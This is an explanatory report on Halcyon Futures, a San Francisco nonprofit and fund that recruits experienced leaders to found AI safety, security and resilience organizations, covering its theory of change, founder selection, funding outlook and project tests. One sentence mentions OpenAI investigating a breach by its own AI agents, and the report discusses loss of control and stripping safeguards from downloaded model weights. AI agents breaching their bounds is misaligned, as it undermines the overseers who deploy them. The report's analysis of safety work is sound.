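# Halcyon Futures: its model for starting AI safety organizations and the case for it

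## What Halcyon Futures is and why it looks for founders

Halcyon Futures is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that recruits experienced leaders to start organizations working on AI safety, AI security and resilience. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because their makers lose control of them. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm that isn't prevented, for instance by stockpiling protective masks. Halcyon's main activity is incubation, which means giving founders money, contacts and advice before or just after they start an organization. Halcyon Ventures, a venture fund under the same leadership, invests in companies with similar aims. Neither is connected to the anti-ransomware company called Halcyon or to the Washington incubator for social enterprises with the same name.

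### From a venture firm to a nonprofit

Mike McCormick, the founder, comes from venture capital, where investors buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few grow large. He ran a small fund and then became a partner at GPV, a San Francisco firm with more than $1 billion under management, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. (MATS is a training program for AI safety researchers where McCormick and his colleague Ross Matican are mentors.) Most of what is public about his reasons for moving from investing to grantmaking comes from McCormick himself, in a long October 2025 interview, The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick*. He had been thinking about very powerful AI since 2016 or 2017, and felt that most of Silicon Valley saw AI as a way to make better business software. The Covid pandemic persuaded him that the near future could look radically different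 from the present. He left GPV in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and began making grants in AI safety, AI security and biosecurity.

The nonprofit followed about a year later. McCormick's own profile, which Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* reproduces, gives 2023 as the founding year, which fits his remark in the interview that Halcyon had started two years earlier. Another online profile, *Mike Mccormick*, lists him as Halcyon's chief executive from 2022, perhaps because it counts his first year of independent grantmaking. It dates the fund to 2025.

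McCormick was worried about AI and left venture capital because he thought it was a "really narrow tool" for a global problem. Investors can only back things that a company might sell at a profit, and he also wanted to influence policy and fund research, nonprofits and public communication, which give investors no return. Unusual ideas were also hard to get past an investment committee. He told The Delphi Podcast that at a large firm, winning over a company's chief executive was perhaps 20% of the work of getting a deal done, and winning over his own colleagues was the other 80%. He acknowledged that ambition also played a part, since he would have been the most junior partner and wanted something he could shape himself.

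McCormick added the fund once it seemed clear to him that large companies would solve some of the problems he cared about. Donors to the nonprofit expect nothing back, while the fund's investors hope for a return. He compares the nonprofit to a venture firm's "platform team", the staff who build useful contacts for the firm's portfolio companies, because it had already spent two years getting to know AI companies, researchers and lawmakers. As the fund's only general partner, he makes the investment decisions. He consults an advisory board that, by his account, includes people who lead alignment research at Anthropic and cybersecurity at Google DeepMind. This arrangement lets him move quickly on odd ideas, but it also means he has no partners who could stop a bad one.

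### The theory of change

A theory of change is the steps by which an organization expects its work to produce the result it wants. McCormick described parts of Halcyon's theory at different points in the interview, so putting them in order takes some inference.

The argument starts with the risks of AI. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that authoritarian governments could use AI to watch all their citizens, and that AI already makes it somewhat easier for a relative amateur to create a dangerous virus. AI tools also give hackers more ways into companies and governments. The most extreme risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a system much more capable than they are. He thinks people can find the other risks worrying without accepting that one.

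McCormick says the world spends less than a hundredth, maybe a thousandth, as much on addressing these risks as it does on making AI more capable. He gave no source for the ratio. As a rough check, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model posted on a forum, uses a figure of $0.22 billion for annual AI safety funding in 2025. If that were a thousandth of capabilities spending, capabilities spending would be $220 billion, which is believable for a year of heavy data-center building. But philanthropy leaves out the safety work that AI companies pay for themselves, so McCormick's ratio is a safer guide to which kind of spending is larger than to the exact size of the gap.

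A bad scare may not be enough to close this gap, though McCormick used to think it would be. About a year into the pandemic, he told a friend who funds a lot of biosecurity work that the world must now be preparing properly for the next one. The friend told him he was naive, because people were sick of the subject and it had become a partisan issue. McCormick says he is now less confident that small disasters make societies act sensibly. This is probably why Halcyon wants organizations in place before a disaster happens, though that is an inference.

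McCormick says that when he started Halcyon, it was "much more about talent than money". He reasons that excellent entrepreneurs and executives are good at raising funds and recruiting staff, so finding the leader brings in both money and staff. Leaders are, in his word, "upstream" of everything else a problem needs. When describing how he picks investments, he said that any good idea will have occurred to 25 other people, and that what matters is who is well placed to carry it out. He was talking about companies, and though it is natural to extend the point to nonprofits, he did not do so himself.

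McCormick argues that a shortage of peers keeps such leaders out. AI safety grew up largely among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalist community around Berkeley. He imagines a 40-year-old who has run a big company going to an AI safety conference where everybody seems to be 23 and a little quirky. The visitor is not sure what to make of it and drifts away. People copy those they respect, he argues, and few want to be "the first weirdo to jump in the pool". Halcyon is meant to be a place where such leaders can find peers, and its grants and retreats serve the same purpose.

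McCormick bases this diagnosis on people he knows and on his own career change. He does not say how many senior people came and left, and some may have left because the work did not interest them. Halcyon can still help those who did want company, even if they are a minority.

The "upstream" argument is weakest at a later step. If an able leader arrives, raises money and hires well, the field gains a larger organization, but the argument doesn't show that the organization will reduce risk. A talented fundraiser can build up a useless project as efficiently as a good one. McCormick tries to address this by looking for mission alignment, the degree to which a founder or investor is motivated by reducing risk and not only by profit or status. He admits that good founders are sometimes good at faking it.

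### The debate over founders

A month after the interview, Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, made a broader case for the same conclusion in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). He argued that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status, better pay and better access to offices and advisers than people who build organizations, so would-be founders become researchers or go elsewhere. He added that the skeptical, cautious, theoretical temperament that makes people worry about AI catastrophe rarely leads them to start companies, and that funders had sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organizations.

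Kidd's numbers come from MATS. Applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, while deployed research talent grew only 1.25-fold. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 1.25-fold a year it would grow about sixfold, and even the lower target requires about 1.33-fold a year. If one accepts the target, there is a shortfall. It is less clear whether founders would fill it, because a lack of money or a high bar for admission would produce the same gap between applicants and people at work.

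Kidd was open about the weakness of his case. He labeled the post "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like", declared a conflict of interest as a founder, and listed ChatGPT as coauthor. He also recommended Halcyon by name, but his praise is not fully independent, since MATS lists McCormick and Matican among its mentors.

The post drew long and often sharp replies on the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum, asked whether the central examples of founders in AI safety were not the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. He regards the big AI companies as the main source of the danger, so he sees the field's most successful founders as a warning. Kidd answered with different examples, such as METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. He added that he knew of two startups from the AI safety world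 that sold training material to AI companies, against about 150 organizations that promote safety. That count is not very reassuring, because one frontier AI company could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by all 150. Kidd named a new frontier company as an exception to his optimism.

Another commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, with recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect they could point to was one participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety, left persuaded, and a few months later took a job building more capable AI at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies. That is reassuring about MATS, which trains researchers, but Halcyon chooses people for their ability to build large things, and one of them would do more harm if they ended up advancing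 AI capabilities.

Habryka's other complaint is about the kind of founder Halcyon recruits. He wrote that the best organizations in the field came from people who also wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem while running things. An ordinary startup can do without this because customers soon tell it when it is wrong, but a safety nonprofit has no such market. Another commenter wrote that its feedback comes from funders, AI companies and what is prestigious in the Bay Area, and that a founder who mainly wants to grow will drift toward what these favor. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organization. He was happy for newcomers to team up with experts, but struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

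Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research organizations and that founders should test their ideas on others. But he distinguished testing an idea from publishing original research. He thought that advocacy, training programs and product companies didn't require a research background, and that people mostly learn to found organizations by doing it.

Nanda's version of the objection seems the hardest for Halcyon to dismiss, because its typical recruit has plenty of experience running things but little experience in AI safety. It is also the easiest to act on, because a former chief executive can take a researcher as co-founder. Halcyon's introductions to researchers may matter more for finding such co-founders than for morale. Kidd was hopeful about the results so far and listed seven organizations that Halcyon had helped launch, including the interpretability company Goodfire.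 Habryka was much more pessimistic about all of them and offered a bet, which a small panel trusted by both sides would settle after five years.

A commenter named Cleo objected to founders' appetite for risk. A venture investor can lose only the money put in, but the gains have no limit, so it makes sense to back many wild ideas that are unlikely to fail together. If ten bets cost 1 unit each, nine fail, and the tenth gains 50, the investor is 41 ahead. But a failed AI safety project can do damage well beyond the money spent on it. If one of those nine failures also did harm worth 60, the same portfolio would end up 19 behind. Kidd replied that few safety startups could do much harm, given how hard the rest of the economy is already pushing AI forward. He is surely right about a company that insures AI products or a group that stockpiles masks. But Cleo's caution looks like the better rule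 for the minority of projects that could do such harm, such as those that make AI models more capable as a side effect.

It is also possible that great founders need no help. Kidd raised this objection himself and cited Y Combinator, the startup program, as proof that support and success go together. But Y Combinator chooses from a very large pool, and many of its successful founders might have succeeded anyway. Kidd's own history is better evidence, because he says that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 he would have found it hard to make the connections that let MATS grow. One commenter argued that founders deserve extra credit because the organization and its jobs might not exist without them. By the same test, Halcyon's counterfactual impact, the difference its help made, is large only if the founder would otherwise have stayed where they were or built something worse.

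### Money or founders

AI safety had modest funding when McCormick and Kidd made their arguments, but that may soon change. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Alexander Berger, who heads the large funder Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. His projection depends on OpenAI also going public, and it covers every charitable cause, so only some of the money would go to AI safety.

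Even a small share would be a lot of money for this field. In its base case, *AI safety philanthropic capital* projects that annual funding will rise from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion, about 13%. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent by 2032. These figures come from a model, and the jump depends on when shareholders sell and what they choose to support. If the model is even roughly right, the field will have too few organizations fit to receive the money in 2028.

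As of late 2026, most of the money has not arrived. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Small early grants are still hard to find. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging a little over $40,000, is closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces its successor, which has about $1 million and, its organizers believe, could spend several times more. *We need unhobbled donors* also asks people to give before the expected money arrives. Both pieces are appeals for money, so one would expect them to report a shortage, but the size of the new fund is a fact.

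Evidence on the supply of founders is thinner and mixed. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, by Kidd's count, and he reports that Catalyze Impact, an incubator, received a large number of applications from researchers. *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* describes the eleven that came through its program in the winter of 2024–25. One of Kidd's commenters doubted that founding was still undervalued. People willing to found organizations do not seem scarce, but McCormick's claim is about those who have already run something large, and none of these counts lists them separately.

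Early money looks like the tighter constraint today, but from about 2028 the main constraint is more likely to be a shortage of capable leaders. That makes Halcyon's bet on talent stronger now than when McCormick first made it. An organization takes a year or two to become able to spend tens of millions of dollars well, so the people who will run it in 2028 need to start soon. As well as new founders, the field could use good managers to expand existing groups, and it needs people to assess all the grants.

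A leader whom Halcyon recruits this winter may well end up raising money from people whose wealth depends on the companies the new organization is supposed to check. Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate a breach by its AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

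## How Halcyon chooses founders and what it gives them

McCormick's interview with The Delphi Podcast is also the main source on how Halcyon chooses people. He knows best what he looks for and what he offers, but his account alone can't show that he applies his tests consistently, that the people he turned away would have done worse, or that founders found the help as useful as he thinks. He was also using the interview to recruit, and ended it by inviting talented listeners to get in touch. His admissions that make Halcyon look less rigorous probably deserve the most trust, since he had little reason to invent them.

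### Two tests for a founder

McCormick says Halcyon's mandate is to find people who have founded big companies, run big teams inside them, or held very senior posts in government or academia. Halcyon often meets them before they have an idea. They are worried about AI but don't know whether to start a company, start a nonprofit, or spend a few months thinking. He says he doesn't mind which kind of organization they choose, as long as it is ambitious and makes the world more secure.

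McCormick's first test is founder-market fit, the match between a founder's experience and the problem the new organization takes on. Someone who wants to build software for evaluating AI models is more convincing if they have already built a company that makes programming tools and sold it to Google. His more detailed example was a company, still secret at the time, that was planning very large computing clusters able to keep out a hostile state's spies. Several people had brought him that idea. He contrasted a 25-year-old former Google product manager with someone who had spent 20 years in US intelligence protecting critical infrastructure. He wouldn't absolutely rule out the first, but the founders he backed were more like the second.

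This test works best when the new problem resembles an old one. Governments have decades of practice at keeping spies out of computers, so a long record in that work is good evidence. Nobody has 20 years of experience in controlling a system more capable than people, so a distinguished career in another field is much weaker evidence for an investor.

The second test is mission alignment, which McCormick says he cares about most. He wants to know whether a founder sees the work as a calling or just sees a large market. Good founders can fake this, so he is a little reluctant to discuss his thesis in public, in case he teaches people what to say to him.

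McCormick therefore looks for founders who have made what he calls "expensive choices", such as walking away from an easy path to money and prestige. He took a big pay cut himself and likes to see others do the same. He also favors founders who think seriously about how their companies will be governed.

The podcast's host remarked that an investor can at least check a past sacrifice. That's true, but its size depends on what the founder is moving to. An executive who leaves for a nonprofit salary gives up money with little prospect of getting it back, while one who leaves to start an AI company during a boom may be making the most profitable move available. So the test is weakest for companies, where people have the most reason to fake conviction. Halcyon's own grants also make the test slightly less reliable, since they reduce the financial loss of leaving a job.

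McCormick judges founders partly on impression. When the host asked for a case in which a founder had looked right at first and then turned out not to be, he said that a lot of the time it was "just like the vibe", though he hated to admit it because it sounded unscientific and maybe unfair. He is put off by constant name-dropping and by founders who are always selling and never explore the idea with him. One founder told him every week for about six weeks that the investment round would close the following week.

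That last example is stronger evidence than a general impression, because the founder kept saying something false. Visible insecurity, which McCormick also counts against people, is much weaker evidence. The host pointed out that some first-time founders are just nervous, and McCormick advised them to find good mentors. People who have pitched to investors for years know how to seem relaxed, and so do skilled fakers, so judging by manner probably favors both over honest beginners.

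### What a year of acquaintance adds

When someone comes to the fund through the nonprofit, McCormick says, he and his colleagues have usually known them for more than a year before investing. Other founders, he says, introduce themselves, mention three offers from other investors and give him 48 hours to decide. He can't ask them to wait a year, because by then they would be raising a later and larger round, so he has to find a way to "speed run" the process.

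The extra time let McCormick hear the founder claim repeatedly that a funding round was about to close. In a 48-hour deal, he would have heard the claim once and had no easy way of knowing it was untrue. Over a year, he can also see how people behave when they aren't asking him for an investment, and whether they stay interested in the problem after the first excitement has passed.

McCormick estimated that a quarter to a third of the fund's investments had begun with Halcyon's work on career transitions. The rest were companies already raising their first or second round. He may have known some of those founders for years through other routes, but for much of the portfolio he probably lacked that long acquaintance, which was his best protection against faked conviction.

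### From advice to investment

Halcyon's help usually starts with conversations about what a person might do next. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that Halcyon has advised more than 100 people on moving into AI safety and has incubated 20 organizations. The site gives no source for these figures, which probably come from Halcyon. If they are roughly right, Halcyon advised at least five people for every organization it incubated. Some of the people who didn't start an organization may have joined existing groups, which could be just as useful, and some may have stayed where they were.

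For some people the next step is a career-transition grant, which lets them leave a job and spend time deciding what to found or join. McCormick mentioned grants to the founders of Goodfire and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. In Goodfire's case, he offered grants to Eric Ho, who was then running another company, and to a colleague of Ho's. He asked Ho whether he would quit if he had the grant, and Ho said yes. According to Granted AI, Halcyon sets the amount of each grant case by case.

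Most of the people Halcyon works with never receive a grant. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that many are already rich, or can change jobs so quickly that the money makes little difference. This is easy to believe of someone who has sold a company, but less likely to be true of the senior officials and academics he also wants, who may have a mortgage and little wealth. The grants could therefore have a large effect on who is able to work with Halcyon.

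McCormick thinks people come to Halcyon mostly for the network and the feeling of having found their peers. He believes the lack of such peers keeps leaders out of the field. Halcyon provides this partly through retreats. At one, about 20 leaders from AI and AI security stood on a floor grid according to whether they wanted AI development to be faster or slower and more or less centralized, which quickly showed near-strangers where they disagreed. Before deciding what to build, Ho and his colleague met leading AI researchers at a retreat.

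Halcyon also makes private introductions. McCormick's examples were a founder who had just sold a company to Google for half a billion dollars, a partner at one of the top venture firms, and a billionaire turned philanthropist who might have dinner with a newcomer. They can reassure a hesitant executive and may later put in money, but they are less able than the researchers at the retreats to judge whether a technical plan would reduce risk.

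Once an organization exists, the nonprofit can make a founding grant or the fund can invest. McCormick wants to be a company's first investor. He called the timing "totally bespoke", so a founder can't count on a decision by any particular date. According to Granted AI, Halcyon also introduces founders to co-founders, helps with operations and serves on boards.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. Donations pay for much of the work of finding and advising founders, and a fund whose investors hope for a profit then gets an early chance to buy into their companies. McCormick runs both the advising and the fund. He says he has no preference between companies and nonprofits, and that Halcyon has helped start many nonprofits. But only a company can earn the fund a return, and an adviser in his position could unintentionally nudge an undecided person toward starting one.

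### The fellows

Halcyon also mentors fellows at MATS, where it looks for rather different people. Ross Matican, who works on Halcyon's investments and grants, runs its San Francisco Bay Area stream with McCormick. He started out as a technology reporter and later worked at the venture firm Bessemer. MATS lists two kinds of fellow for the stream.

The first kind of fellow builds a product or an organization. They need strong technical skills, such as software engineering, machine learning or mathematics, and expertise in AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity. They should also have worked on a usable product and have a general understanding of business. They choose their own project and don't need a refined idea or pitch, but Halcyon expects them to build. It also wants people who are open to changing course and to failing.

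The second kind is a generalist with at least five years' experience in recruiting, human resources, executive search or people-focused business operations. Halcyon's priority for them is to go through the thousands of people in its contact database and work out who might suit its portfolio companies or other parts of its network. Halcyon would like them to know one of its fields well enough to understand a candidate's profile and talk sensibly with the companies.

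None of this requires the seniority that McCormick emphasizes elsewhere, and someone with five years in recruiting is far less senior than someone who has run a large company. But the builders in this stream must already have the specialist knowledge that a former chief executive usually lacks, so Halcyon could follow Neel Nanda's advice by introducing them to its senior recruits. MATS doesn't mention any plan to do so, and fellows with "full freedom" may prefer to start something of their own.

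The matching project fits less well with McCormick's argument that good leaders recruit staff themselves. If their own recruiting were enough, Halcyon would have less reason to search thousands of contacts for them. Perhaps good leaders can persuade people to join but don't know whom to ask in an unfamiliar field, in which case a contact database would help.

### Programs with open applications

Halcyon finds most of its founders through personal contact, judging by how McCormick describes his work. Other programs that help people start AI safety organizations invite anyone to apply. They include Catalyze Impact, whose pilot produced eleven organizations, and the Founders Residency at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations. The residency's next group starts in January 2027.

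| | Halcyon | Catalyze Impact's pilot | Constellation's residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Mostly personal contact | Open application | Open application with references, then one or two conversations |
| Stage | Often before there is an idea | A preliminary plan, or willingness to join someone who has one | A settled and tested plan |
| Length | Not fixed | About two months online, then one in London | Six months, mostly in person |
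| Money | Grants for a minority, and possibly a founding grant or investment | Stipend on request, and access to donors and investors | No direct funding, but introductions to funders |
| Equity | The fund takes a stake if it invests | Not mentioned in the call for applications | None |

Catalyze Impact puts much of its effort into helping strangers find co-founders. Its *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* describes an online phase in which participants work on joint projects, see how well they get along and decide whether to continue together. Catalyze looked for people with technical skills, entrepreneurial or operational skills, or a mixture of both, and expected all of them to understand AI safety reasonably well.

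This kind of matching seems to be difficult. In an earlier plan, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, Catalyze Impact aimed for at least three in five participants to find a co-founder they were still working with four months after the program. Yet at least seven of the eleven organizations it introduced afterward name only one founder, though some may have found partners later. Halcyon avoided the problem with Goodfire by recruiting two people who already worked together.

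Catalyze's funding suits people at an earlier stage of their careers. Its program planned to spend $146,000 on three months of stipends for 20 participants, or about $2,400 a month each, with accommodation on top. For nonprofits that get going, donors in Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* can offer roughly $50,000 to $300,000. Most of the pilot's founders were researchers or engineers, which is consistent with McCormick's view that executives won't come unless someone seeks them out. But the program's terms were unlikely to attract many executives anyway.

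Catalyze reports more than 200 applicants for the pilot. Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* (2025) adds that participants credited the program either with making their organization possible or with speeding up their progress by 11 months on average. People who have just had free help may overstate its value, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done with the same support. Still, Catalyze asked participants what the program had changed, and anyone who wants to judge Halcyon's counterfactual impact would need to ask the founders it supports the same question.

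Constellation takes people at a later stage. It expects most teams to have funding already and can introduce the others to funders that make grants of $250,000 or more. Founders don't need to have started anything before. They get desks for up to four people, a staff member who advises them and a building full of potential colleagues, but no curriculum. Constellation argues that money matters at this stage but that the right people and candid feedback are scarcer, which is close to McCormick's view of what his own recruits need.

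It also turns away people who are still deciding what to build. An earlier Constellation incubator accepted entrepreneurs without an idea, according to the 2025 list *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*. Constellation now believes there is plenty of support for exploration, and directs such people to a fellowship with a senior mentor. That may suit a young researcher, but it's hard to picture a 45-year-old executive taking it up. Halcyon is therefore unusual in being willing to spend a year talking with someone who has no plan.

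### Whom a network finds and whom it misses

The best argument for Halcyon's approach is that it can reach people who would never apply to a program. Programs that take applications choose among people who have already decided to change careers. A serving chief executive usually hasn't decided, and may not want the board to know they are considering it. McCormick can have dinner with that executive, introduce a few peers and ask what it would take for the executive to leave. If the executive does leave, Halcyon can more credibly claim to have made the difference than a program that picked someone who was going to found an organization anyway.

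Personal contact also saves effort. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon was himself and two or three others. A team that small would struggle to read hundreds of applications properly. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group that also gives grants, explains in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts because it has limited capacity to evaluate people. It treats this as temporary and plans to invite proposals from the public.

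The drawback is that Halcyon may never consider able people who know nobody there. For example, it invited "friends and colleagues" to a happy hour at a New York bar and told them they could each bring a guest or two. The party wasn't meant for selecting founders, but a network that grows through guests will mostly reach people like those already in it. A hospital administrator in Ohio or a retired general in Poland might have the experience a resilience project needs but is unlikely to be invited to such an event.

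McCormick compares the way the fund attracts people to an obscure Halloween costume that means nothing to 49 people out of 50 and delights the one who recognizes it. He meant this as a strength, and it does help build trust quickly. But the 49 include people with the right skills who have never encountered the field's ideas, and many of the senior outsiders Halcyon exists to recruit.

Open programs still have some of this problem. Constellation asks for references and a plan that founders have tested on people who know the area, which is easier for those who already have contacts. But a stranger can apply and get an answer. Strangers have also been able to apply for money to change careers. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was taking applications from people who wanted to move into work on global catastrophic risks, including those just starting out. It would consider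 paying for anything from graduate study to a period of exploration.

Halcyon could reach more people while keeping its personal approach. The MATS stream already gives less senior people a way in, and a short yearly call for nominations from outside AI and venture capital would do something similar for leaders. At present, the most public invitation is the one McCormick made at the end of the interview on a podcast whose regular listeners are mostly interested in cryptocurrency.

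## How Halcyon judges whether a project reduces risk

An able and sincere founder can still build something that makes AI more dangerous, so Halcyon has to judge projects as well as people. McCormick described his main test on The Delphi Podcast. It uses the retreat's floor grid, which has slower or faster AI on one axis and centralized or decentralized AI on the other. Halcyon tries to back projects that people in all four quadrants would want.

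### What the grid tests

McCormick finds the choice hard and says his own position on the grid changes. Slowing down might give the world more time to prepare, but if only the US slowed, China or North Korea might be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A single owner of such a system could use it to watch and control everyone else. If it were almost free and had no limits, somebody would probably do great harm with it. He adds that "centralized" can also refer to how many developers are at the frontier, and he leans toward a stable balance among several of them, as with nuclear weapons.

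The test is attractive because Halcyon can act without settling how fast AI will develop or who will control it. A stockpile of protective masks passes easily, because it would save lives in a pandemic whatever the answers.

McCormick then weakened the test. When the podcast's host said that the slow half of the grid seemed out of the question, McCormick roughly agreed, citing the Trump administration's enthusiasm for speed, the race between AI companies, the money at stake and the technology's military value. Those are reasons to expect that AI won't slow down, but the grid was about what people wanted, and someone can want AI to slow down without expecting it to.

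There are two possible tests. The first is whether people with opposing views would all support a project, and under that test the people in the slow half still count. The second is whether a project will help in whatever future arrives, so it makes sense to give an unlikely future less weight. Suppose a project would do 10 units of good if the race continues, and 2 units of harm if the world could otherwise have slowed down. It fails the first test. Under the second, someone who is 90% sure the race will continue expects a net gain of 8.8 units and approves it. McCormick describes the first test, but his answer to the host fits the second.

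### Secure computing clusters in each quadrant

The difference matters for the still-secret company that plans highly secure computing clusters. McCormick wants such clusters in the US or allied countries. Each would draw at least a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. One aim is to stop spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. McCormick did not apply the four quadrants to this company, so what follows is one way to do it.

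People who want AI development to be fast and centralized have the strongest reason to support the clusters. They want the leader to stay ahead, and a rival could get the leader's work at little cost through theft.

Among people who prefer fast, decentralized AI development, some want five or ten competing developers, each of which would need to protect its models. For those who want powerful models that anyone can download, guarding the weights is pointless.

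People in the slow, centralized quadrant would like the security but not the extra gigawatt. An agreement to slow down would not last long if somebody could steal the best model and keep developing it, and inspectors could check a few guarded sites more easily than many scattered ones. But they would rather secure existing clusters. People in the slow, decentralized quadrant have the most reason to object, since new capacity speeds up AI and expensive fortified sites concentrate it in a few hands.

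Security therefore has fairly wide support, but the company would supply it together with additional computing power, which does not. If its customers would otherwise have built the same capacity with weaker protection, the company mostly adds security. If they would have waited for a secure site, it also speeds up AI. Someone who thinks the US and China will race whatever happens may welcome a well-protected American lead, perhaps because it leaves time for safety work. Someone who thinks governments could still stop the race will see a large investment that pays off best if the race continues.

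### The reply from people who want a pause

McCormick accepts that a pause might give the world time to prepare, but calls it "totally not feasible". He doubts the US would ever pass a law requiring one, and asks how it would get China and other developers to stop too.

This is a strong argument against the US stopping alone, but a weaker one against an international agreement. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) makes the milder argument that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, though it would need support from the US and China. McCormick sees the same obstacle, but Chatham House treats it as a problem for diplomats to solve. He may well be right that they will fail, but a funder that assumes they will has little reason to back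 work that would improve their chances.

People who favor a pause can also reply that work that helps the race continue may pass a test that assumes the race will continue. McCormick's remarks give this some support. He told The Delphi Podcast that safety and security are "prerequisites to deployment", because large companies hesitate to use AI agents while they fear leaks and lawsuits. Later he said that further progress may depend on revenue from real-world use of AI. Together, these remarks imply that a good security product could speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell, even if the product works as intended. The effect of any one startup is probably small, but the argument applies to much of what the fund wants to buy.

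Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies. McCormick keeps some distance from that movement, but his fund's advisers include senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They can tell him whether a technical idea is sound, but are less likely to warn him that a project helps companies like their own too much.

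Halcyon could partly answer this objection by asking whether a project would make it harder to slow AI development later. Some of the work it is interested in would make slowing down easier. For example, its MATS page lists monitoring large computing clusters as a possible project, and governments would need something like that to check whether others were keeping to a pause.

### Protection at several layers

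McCormick also uses the idea of defense in depth, which means protecting people at several independent layers so that one failure does not let the harm through. His example was a virus that someone creates with help from AI. Developers can leave virus data out of a model's training material, as some makers of biology models already do. Testers can try to get dangerous answers out of the finished model, so that developers can train it not to give them. Companies can detect and remove users who get around those limits. If all of that fails, masks, vaccines and antiviral drugs can still limit the outbreak.

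If three layers each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in a thousand would get through. In practice, layers can fail together. Someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to drop its limits, and no company monitors how they use it. Masks work just as well in that case, which is a good reason to pay for protection outside the AI companies. Defense in depth is less useful for choosing between projects. Nearly any protection counts as another layer, so Halcyon can't use the idea to decide whether its next million dollars should go to masks or to better monitoring.

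McCormick also draws on defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without trying to speed up or stop technology as a whole. He called it "a pretty good distillation of what we care about" and credits it to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The idea fits masks better than software, because a program that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a thief. Such a program helps the hospital more than the thief only if the hospital gets it early and fixes the flaws quickly.

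Halcyon's page at MATS names four areas of work:

- AI safety and alignment, where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend
- biosecurity and pandemic prevention
- cybersecurity for AI models and critical infrastructure
- field-building, which includes recruitment and public communications

The first area also includes AI consciousness and moral status, which have no obvious place on the grid. McCormick worries that AI could destroy jobs faster than people can adjust, but he expects society to adapt in the long run and concentrates on security and resilience instead.

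### Judging research with the UK government

Halcyon Futures was also an original backer of the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that also included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and has since grown to £27 million. The institute does not give Halcyon's share. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a summary of tax filings, puts the charity's total assets at $3.3 million in 2024, so its share was probably small unless donations rose sharply in 2025.

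The Alignment Project chose its grantees far more formally than Halcyon seems to choose its own projects. It received more than 800 applications and assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined a shortlist of 101 in depth, and 60 of those won funding.

Halcyon does not appear to have published a method for scoring projects or an evaluation of how much its past work has reduced risk. Grantable lists three Halcyon grants to organizations in 2024, all for "general support". Founders Pledge, another charitable funder, gives its reasons for each grant. For one, it argued that paying for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions now would cost far less than rebuilding them later. A reader can disagree with that argument, or check in a few years whether the institutions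 survived. If Halcyon wrote down what it expected from each project, it could at least find out where it had been wrong, though a numerical score would not make its judgments accurate, since nobody can measure a catastrophe that didn't happen.

### Nonprofit or company

McCormick gave no fixed rule for whether a project should become a nonprofit or a company, but much depends on who will pay. A hospital will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking patient records. Most of the benefit of preventing a pandemic would go to other people, so the hospital has much less reason to pay for that, and donors or governments have to fund it.

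Customers give a company income that doesn't depend on donors, but they and later investors can also pull it away from its original purpose. McCormick therefore likes founders who consider making their company a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic chose this form so its board could pursue profit together with its public mission and the interests of people the company affects.

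The form allows directors to put safety first but does little to require it. Variant's *AI Governance* points out that the public has no standing to sue, and that companies often state their missions too vaguely to enforce. For example, the food company Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" as one of its official public benefits.

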